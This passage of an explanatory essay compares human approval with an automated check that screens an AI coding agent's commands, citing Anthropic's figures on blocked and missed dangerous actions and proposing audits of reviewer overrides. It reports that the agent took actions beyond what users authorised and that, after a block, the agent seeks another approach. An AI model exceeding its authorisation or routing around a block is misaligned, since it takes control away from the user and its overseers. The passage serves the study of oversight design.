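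In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Keeping their approval as a second layer would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 of 1,053, but it would also have required asking about every routine action.

Anthropic was testing its own product on obviously dangerous commands. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result for an earlier version, which let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it, whereas the user would have known that they had not.

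The same check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. After a block, the agent usually looks for another approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People therefore review only a small number of cases, but the automated check determines which ones. For irreversible actions such as deleting a database, there is good reason to require the person's approval even when the check raises no alarm, because the person knows what they wanted.

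Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about the same approval fatigue as Anthropic, but they would redesign the agent and the reviewer's job before giving up on human judgement. Anthropic compared its automated check with reviewers as they now work, not with rested reviewers who see a few well-chosen requests. A company should test the check against rested reviewers like these before it removes human approval from consequential actions. For thousands of harmless commands, the evidence already favours the automated check.

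An organisation can measure the effect of its reviewers by studying their disagreements with the system, since removing a reviewer changes nothing when the two agree. For example, an independent panel might examine 100 random overrides of yes-or-no decisions, without knowing which answer came from whom, and find that the reviewer was right in 35 and the system in 65. The overrides would then have added a net 30 errors. A sample of this size would also suggest that the system was probably right in more than half of all such disagreements. The organisation should still look at what the 35 corrections prevented, since averting a single disaster could outweigh the harm from the 65 mistaken overrides.

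If the reviewer's overrides do more harm than good after that weighting, and better evidence and working conditions have not helped, the organisation has a strong case for ending prior approval of those decisions where the law allows it. It should keep the random audit and a way to appeal, because the system may get worse or face new kinds of cases. At the lender, replacing full approval with escalation and a weekly audit would free 87 hours of officers' time, some of which could go to applicants who dispute the software's decisions.
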